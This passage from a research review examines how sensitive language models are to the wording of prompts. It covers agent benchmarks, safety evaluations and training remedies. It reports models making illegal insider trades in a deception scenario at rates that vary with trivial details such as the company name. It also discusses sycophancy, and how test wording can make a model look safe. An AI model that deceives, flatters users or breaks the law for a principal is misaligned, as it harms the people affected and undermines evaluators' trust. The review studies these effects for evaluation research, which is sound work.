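*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also scores agents separately on repeated runs, changed tasks and failures in the tools they rely on.

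Of the changes covered by the robustness score, rewording gave agents the most trouble. Most agents coped almost perfectly when a tool timed out or returned an error, or when a date arrived in a different format. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures well but remain vulnerable to a change of phrasing. This may be partly because the technical failures were mild. The testers triggered a fault in one call out of five, and their program often retried the call successfully before the agent saw any error.

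#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, although their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. This comparison uses the overall reliability score, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes agents less sensitive to rewording. The models in the two groups also differ in size and age.

Comparing one model with and without reasoning would be more informative. An earlier edition of the tracker included GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a ratio of 0.894, only slightly higher than the 0.872 without added reasoning. The two editions seem to have used different numbers of runs, and with so few tasks, a real benefit might not have shown up.

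### Whether the rewordings kept the meaning

These ratios are based on the assumption that each rewording makes the same request as the original. The testers instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the information and removed rewordings shorter than ten characters. Rabanser and colleagues do not describe any human check of meaning, such as the one experts did for Brittlebench.

Two examples in the paper would fail such a check. In an airline task, the customer has three checked bags. In one rewording, the customer is bringing "a few bags", three in total, which could include a cabin bag. An agent could reasonably book fewer than three checked bags, but this would leave the database in the wrong state. This rewording comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, so it doesn't affect the table directly.

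The other example does come from the main setting. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording mentions France and asks directly about Paris, which saves the agent two steps and could hide a loss in performance elsewhere.

The instructions for GPT-4o also encouraged changes that carry information, such as hedges like "I think" and self-corrections like "I mean". Asking to fly on 20 May is not quite the same request as saying "I think it was 20 May", and a careful agent might ask the customer to confirm the date in the second case.

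Even a small share of spoiled rewordings could account for a ratio like the one in the worked example. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks and is completely steady, but one rewording in ten drops something the task depends on, and the agent then fails. Its accuracy falls to 80% × 0.9 = 72%, and its ratio is 0.90. Nobody has published the share of spoiled rewordings in this study. Spoiled rewordings can't explain the differences between models on their own, because all the models received rewordings made in the same way. But they could mean that even the steadiest agents are closer to the maximum than their ratios suggest.

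### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Developers test models for behaviour as well as accuracy, including whether a model lies or tries to persuade users of something harmful. The result is usually the rate at which the model does so. If that rate depends on how the test is worded, a model could look safe because the testers happened to choose a favourable wording.

In mid-2026, participants in a training programme for AI safety researchers looked for such effects in 14 models of widely varying ability. They used tests of honesty, attempts to persuade, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the prompts in 26 ways, from typos and format changes to changes in tone, sentiment and framing. Other language models judged the replies.

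The results did not support the participants' expectation that more capable models would be less sensitive to prompt changes, or their expectation that deeper changes would have larger effects than typos. A change that affected one model on one test often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on another model or test.

The one exception was presenting a request as hypothetical, which consistently increased sycophancy, and did so more in less capable models. A few Llama models at the bottom of the range accounted for much of that link with capability. The 26 changes and three tests made 78 combinations, and about four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none of the changes had any effect.

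The experiment is weak evidence for any view. It took five days, and it used only two basic prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. The participants ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times. For a model that lies half the time, eight answers (four to each of two prompts) give a rate with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) = 18 points.

That much noise could hide a fairly large effect, so the lack of a clear relation with capability does not show that none exists. Many models also scored close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts, which left their scores little room to move in one direction.

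On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompts changed almost all the models' scores by more than repeating the original prompts did. Wording therefore probably affected sycophancy, in ways that differed from model to model. The pattern was less clear on the other two tests.

Some of that effect may not be brittleness. Correcting a typo or removing a line break doesn't change what a request means, but a change of sentiment gives the model information about the user. Framing a question as hypothetical changes the question. Someone who asks for feedback on an imaginary plan has less to lose from flattery than someone about to spend their savings on a real one, and a model might reasonably be gentler about the imaginary plan. A test of sycophancy has no correct answer, so the testers must decide which differences in wording ought to matter.

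### An insider tip in 36 wordings

A second informal experiment examined a single moral decision in much more depth, using a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had devised for a study of deception. The model manages investments for a company close to bankruptcy, and a colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal. The experimenters wrote 36 variations of the scenario and ran each 300 times on seven models released in 2024 and 2025.

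GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, refused to trade on the tip. The other four models sometimes traded, and how often depended heavily on the wording. Three of them traded 0% of the time under one variation and between 70% and 88% of the time under another. Changes to phrasing generally mattered more than changes to punctuation or layout.

The cleanest result concerns the name of the company. These are the rates at which Llama 3.3 70B broke the law:

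| Company name | Illegal trades |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by 45 points. With 300 runs per name, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so chance can't explain it. The names give the model no reason to treat the tip differently, so this is brittleness even though there is no answer key.

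The full rewrites are less convincing. In the original, the tip comes from a reliable source and concerns a coming merger. In one rewrite, it comes from "a contact" and concerns a major acquisition that the company will announce the next day. A trader might trust a contact less, feel more pressure with only a day left, and doubt that the buyer's shares will rise. A model that responds to these details may be responding to a change in meaning rather than surface form.

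All four models also broke the law more often under the published wording than on average across the variations. The experimenters suggest two explanations, neither of which the experiment tests. The original wording may contain subtle cues that encourage the trade, or the models may have read the study, or text about it, during training and be imitating the behaviour it describes. The second explanation would fit the limit view, since the models would be responding to familiar text with a familiar continuation, as GPT-4 did when it decoded "owl" as "own".

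Size does not seem to explain why some models were steady and others were not. Qwen3 235B did not refuse, although it has about twice as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, which did. The three steady models all come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a more likely explanation is the way these companies train models to refuse illegal requests.

But a rate of 0% can hide an effect of wording, just as a rate near 100% can. Changing the name from Meridian Partners to Phoenix Asset Management multiplied Llama's odds of an illegal trade by ten, from about 0.75:1 to about 7.5:1. If the change had the same effect on the odds of a model that traded illegally once in 10,000 runs under the first name, that model would do so about once in 1,000 runs under the second. In 300 runs, the testers would most likely see no illegal trades under either name. To find out whether the wording affects the model's decision,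 they would need thousands of runs or a scenario in which the model's decisions vary more.

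## Explaining brittleness inside the network and training it away, 2026

Trends across models are hard to interpret because size, data and training all change at once. In an intervention, researchers keep the same network and change one thing, such as the prompt wordings it is trained on. If training can stop a network's answers from depending on wording, then brittleness is not a limit of that network's architecture. A failed attempt proves less, because another training method might still succeed.

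### How wording reaches the answer

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. After each layer, every word fragment has a *hidden state*, which is a list of numbers (about 3,000 in Llama 3.2 3B). The model predicts the next word from the last fragment's hidden state, which by then contains information from the rest of the prompt.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, asked how much a change of wording can alter that prediction. They treat the layers above a chosen point as a function that takes in a hidden state and returns the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient of this function measures how steeply the log-probability changes as the hidden state changes. If two wordings produce slightly different hidden states, then approximately

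change in log-probability = size of gradient × distance between hidden states × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the direction in which the states differ and the direction that raises the answer's probability fastest. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so to first order

|change in log-probability| ≤ size of gradient × distance between hidden states.

For example, if the gradient is 0.1 and the distance is 5, the log-probability can change by at most 0.5, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of at most 1.65.

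Liu and Chu calculated this bound for 11 models: GPT-2 in three sizes, Pythia with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, Qwen1.5 with 0.5 to 4 billion, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into the twelve templates that Zhuo and colleagues used. In Llama 3.2 3B, on school science questions, the distance between two wordings grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank with depth, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose, as it did in the other ten models.

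For contrast, they trained an image classifier on photographs in ten categories. Pictures of the same category moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them, and so "can only learn each sample individually". If that is right, training on one wording should help little with another, which would strongly support the limit view.

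### Why a large bound can go with a small effect

The actual change in log-probability may be far smaller than the bound. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of typically about 1/√3000, or 0.02. If rewording moved the hidden state in a random direction, the log-probability would change by about a fiftieth of what the bound allows. Real rewordings don't move it in random directions, but the distance of 70 is not enough to determine how much of the movement affects the answer.

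The formula is also an approximation for small distances, so it is less informative about the difference in output the further apart two hidden states are. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

Hidden states may also grow longer with depth, since each layer adds its output to what is already there. Two vectors of length *r* at an angle φ are 2*r* sin(φ/2) apart, so the distance between them grows with their length even if their directions stay the same. At 30 degrees, vectors of length 10 are 5.2 apart and vectors of length 100 are 52 apart. The comparison with the image classifier seems to overlook this. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only if they did not scale the language models' vectors the same way.

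Length probably doesn't explain everything. These networks rescale the hidden state before they use it, so if only its length grew, the gradient should shrink in proportion and the bound stay roughly constant. But in some layers of Pythia and GPT-2, the distance dropped suddenly while the gradient jumped, as would happen if the length changed.

Showing that a model pushes equivalent prompts apart also requires comparing them with prompts that are not equivalent. Sadrieh made this comparison in models trained on a range of tasks, using a measure of similarity that ignores length. Every model grouped equivalent prompts, though often only weakly, with two wordings of one question scoring as more similar than two different questions. Under ordinary training, the difference between these scores at the end of the prompt ranged from 0.02 to 0.26, where the maximum score is 1.

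Liu and Chu also set a very strict standard. They ask whether two prompts give an answer exactly the same probability, whereas this report counts a model as brittle only if its answer changes. A model that gives B a probability of 95% under one wording and 80% under another answers B both times.

Some of the variation they measured may be unrelated to the model's choice of answer. Five of the twelve templates stop after the last option, without a cue such as "Answer:" or a request to reply with a letter. After these templates, every answer letter may be an unlikely next word, as was probably the case with some of Hua and colleagues' templates. This would explain why, in every model except the two smaller versions of GPT-2, the template accounted for more of the variation in raw next-word scores than the question did. It would also explain why the log-probability of a wrong option changed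 about as much as that of the correct one.

Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also flipped more often between templates. But each family contributed only two or three models, which is too few to establish a trend, since a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

The distances are more useful for comparing kinds of rewording. Liu and Chu changed one to three words of a prompt at a time. In most of their comparisons, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms chosen by GPT-5.4. They suggest that a typo breaks a word into different fragments, while a paraphrase leaves most fragments unchanged. Typos also did more harm than paraphrases in Brittlebench.

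### Copying one prompt's hidden state into another

To check that the distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu forced it to zero. They ran two wordings of a question through a model, replaced the first prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with the second's, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. Then they compared the result with the second prompt's ordinary output. These are the average differences in log-probability for Qwen1.5 4B on school science questions:

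| Where they replaced the hidden state | Difference in log-probability | Ratio of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway up | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three-quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 2.1 |

All 11 models showed the same pattern on all four tests, with a larger reduction the later the replacement came.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the researchers had replaced the hidden states of the whole prompt, the two outputs would have been identical, because the remaining layers would have had the same input. A difference remained, so they must have replaced only part of it, presumably the state of the last word fragment. The later layers could still use information from the rest of the first prompt. Replacing the state at a higher layer leaves fewer layers that can do this, and after the top layer the difference has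 to be zero in any network, brittle or not. The test confirms only that the effect of wording travels through the hidden state, which is almost the only way it could travel.

Copying a hidden state also copies whatever answer the second prompt was leading to, right or wrong. A more informative test would bring the states closer together without supplying the answer. Sadrieh ran one by adapting CoIN, a training method that rewards a model for giving similar hidden states to different wordings of one example and dissimilar states to different examples. With the reward applied at the end of the prompt, similarity between wordings of one example exceeded similarity between different examples by 0.61 in both models tested, compared with 0.21 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.08 in Qwen3 0.6B when the reward was applied at the end of the answer.

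In both models, the variation between wordings stayed the same or increased slightly, and the average score fell by 0.4 points in the Llama model and 4.4 in the Qwen model. So the closeness of hidden states does not seem to be what matters by itself, since two states can be alike in nearly every respect and still differ in the one direction that determines the choice between A and B.

### Resolving conflicts between wordings

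Sadrieh's own remedy works on the training updates instead. When a model is trained on several wordings of an example, each wording produces slightly different changes to the model's parameters, and ordinary training averages them. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the changes. These conflicts were most common in the early layers, which are closest to the prompt. The 57% figure makes the conflicts look more severe than they were, because even three wordings would conflict on 75% of the parameters if the directions were random.

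The method, Prompt-TIES, keeps the conflicting changes from cancelling each other out:

1. Take some examples from one dataset and write each of them in all of its templates.
2. For each template separately, calculate how every parameter should change to make the correct answers more likely.
3. Drop the smallest 20% of each template's changes.
4. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes to find the direction with the most weight behind it.
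5. Average only the changes in that direction, and apply the result.

Suppose three templates call for changes of +4, +3 and −2 to a parameter. Ordinary training would apply their average, about +1.7. Prompt-TIES discards the −2 and applies the average of the other two, +3.5. Prompt-DARE, a variant that drops a random 20% in the third step, gave similar results.

Sadrieh trained four base models on about 417,000 examples from 48 datasets for tasks including question answering, summarising and classifying reviews as positive or negative. Training updated all the parameters of the two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, but only the parameters that LoRA adds for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

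The test used 11 datasets with other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another or what a pronoun refers to. People had written 5 to 15 templates for each dataset. Sadrieh removed templates that changed the task or that nobody could have answered correctly. For one removed template, the model had to reply "other location" when asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for.

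The table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary averaging of the same batches. Scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, out of 100. The last column is the variance of a question's score across templates, averaged over questions the model could answer under at least one template. For this column, each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | Average | Worst template | Best template | Variance within a question |
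|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, averaging | 50.4 | 28.9 | 61.4 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 30.4 | 59.4 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, averaging | 54.7 | 43.4 | 62.6 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Prompt-TIES | 54.1 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, averaging | 64.0 | 50.8 | 72.4 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Prompt-TIES | 64.3 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B, averaging | 56.1 | 39.4 | 68.8 | 0.034 |
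| Qwen3 8B, Prompt-TIES | 55.0 | 36.7 | 69.8 | 0.034 |

In the two small models, the variance fell by about half, while the average score dropped by less than one point. If every answer had scored either 0 or 1, two random wordings would have produced different scores on about 24% of these questions in Llama 3.2 1B before the change and 13% after it. Both the tasks and the wordings were new, so the improvement did not depend on familiar prompts.

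The larger models gained much less. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA is the reason, because the parameters it adds may not line up between templates in a way that lets the method merge them one by one. The results for Qwen3 8B need particular caution because its output layer, unlike Llama 3.1 8B's, was not trained.

#### How far to trust the halving

The improvement depends on how Sadrieh scored the answers. When the models only had to give the correct option the highest probability, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by 11% in Llama 3.2 1B and by 2% in Qwen3 0.6B. Sadrieh argues that this scoring hides real differences, because a model can rank the options in the same order while its written answers change. If so, much of the gain may lie in how the models write their answers rather than in which answer they prefer.

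The models were also poor at the tasks. Scored by option probability, they got between 46% and 59% right on average, while guessing would get about 42% on this mix of questions. In one question, someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked, and the possible causes were a whispering couple behind or a tall person in front. After ordinary training on many templates, Llama 3.2 1B chose the tall person under only three of seven wordings. A model that is close to guessing may be easily swayed by wording, and its behavior is weak evidence about models that can answer such questions reliably.

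Sadrieh examined this question and five others on which the ordinary model had varied most. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under all seven wordings for four of the six, although one of those four answers was wrong. Because Sadrieh chose the questions on which the ordinary model varied most, almost any other model would probably have looked steadier on them.

### Practised wordings and unseen ones

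People who think brittleness is fading expect the benefits of training to carry over to new wordings, while those who think it is a fundamental limit expect them to stay close to the practised ones. If the benefits do carry over, defenders of the limit view could say only that developers don't yet train models this way. If they don't, supporters of the fading view might reply that a handful of templates per task is too few.

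On the measurement view, training mostly teaches a model the answer format that the scoring rule expects. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), a follow-up to the thesis with the same models and tasks, provides evidence for this. Without training, Llama 3.2 1B scored 5.1 on the test tasks, mainly because it did not follow the prompt's format. Four worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 19.2, and training on a single template per dataset raised it to 47.9. The base version of Qwen3 8B already scored 43.4, and four worked examples raised this to 66.0, close to the best score from training, 67.3.

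The thesis allows a direct comparison of wordings seen in training with unseen ones. The figures below are the gaps, in points, between the best and worst templates. In the middle two columns, the questions are new but the tasks and templates come from the training data. In the last two, the questions, tasks and templates are all new.

| Model | Training tasks, after practice with one template | Training tasks, after practice with many | New tasks, after practice with one template | New tasks, after practice with many |
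|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.1 | 6.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.9 | 6.2 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20.2 | 7.0 | 25.5 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 | 28.3 |

In three of the four models, training on many templates removed about two-thirds of the gap on those templates. On new tasks it removed less than a quarter of the gap, and in Qwen3 8B it removed none. The reductions can be compared between the two halves of the table, but the sizes of the gaps cannot, because the tasks and the number of templates differ.

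The limit view predicts this result, but the last two columns change the task as well as the wording, so a model might fail there because it never learned the task. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) isolates the effect of wording by keeping the task the same. It describes a training method that uses a model's own predictions in place of correct answers. The researchers trained models on 5 or 10 formats of a task and tested them on 5 others. The tasks came from four datasets, all among Sadrieh's 11 test sets.

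Training on more formats generally raised scores, increased agreement and reduced variation on held-out formats, except on one dataset, where 10 formats did slightly worse than 5. So training can help a model handle new wordings of a familiar task, even though it did little to narrow the gap between templates on unfamiliar tasks.

Two narrower experiments support the same conclusion. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a specified distribution, always with the same prompt. The researchers then rephrased the request as a question, rewrote it as structured data, or put an irrelevant remark about the weather before it. For every model, the largest error across prompts after training was smaller than the smallest error before training. The errors also varied less between prompts, although smaller errors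 leave less room to vary. One small Qwen3 model still did worse on the structured prompt, with an error of 1.10, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 on the others.

In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), small models trained on one prompt for classifying film reviews as positive or negative stayed accurate with two other phrasings. The task is easy, so the result may partly be a ceiling effect.

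A developer who trains a model on one task can therefore expect it to be somewhat less brittle when customers phrase that task differently. The evidence is less encouraging for tasks developers did not foresee, which general-purpose models must handle.

### Methods that reward agreement

Some methods go beyond training on varied wordings and directly reward agreement between them. PPCL, for example, penalises a model when different wordings of an example lead to different probabilities for its next words. In the thesis, for Llama 3.2 1B on the training templates, the difference between wordings was 0.109 after training on a single template and 0.024 with PPCL, where 0 means identical probabilities. On new tasks, the difference was 0.070 with a single template and 0.088 with PPCL, so the benefit disappeared.

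Sadrieh and Štefánik compared PPCL and CoIN with simpler ways of arranging the same examples, which mostly did as well or better. The most reliable was to fill each batch with prompts from a single template. This raised the worst template's score from 21.0 to 36.3 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 30.8 to 44.9 in Qwen3 0.6B. But with every method, a gap of 40% to 57% of performance remained between the best and worst templates.

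The two works disagree about details, even though Sadrieh wrote or co-wrote both. The thesis recommends shuffling all the templates together and finds that using one at a time rarely does best. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on shuffled templates raised the worst template's score by 3 points in the thesis but lowered it by 5 in the later paper, under very similar conditions. Differences of a few points between methods are therefore probably not meaningful, but the large remaining gap appears in both works.

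Training on more templates might reduce the brittleness. In the thesis, Llama 3.2 1B scored 27.4 on its worst template for new tasks after training with one template per dataset, and 37.5 after training with all of them, an average of about six per dataset. The improvement wasn't steady, as the score with three templates was only 26.9. A developer could generate thousands of wordings for each task, far more than either work tests. Neither work tests reinforcement learning, which developers of frontier models use heavily, or any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

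The unseen test templates in both works also resembled the training templates. All were tidy prompts that differed in phrasing and structure, and none contained typos. Chatterjee and colleagues found that similar training gave no protection against typos, but typos had little effect on their models even before training. A better test would train a model on templates alone and then give it misspelled questions that it got wrong often enough before training for an improvement to show.
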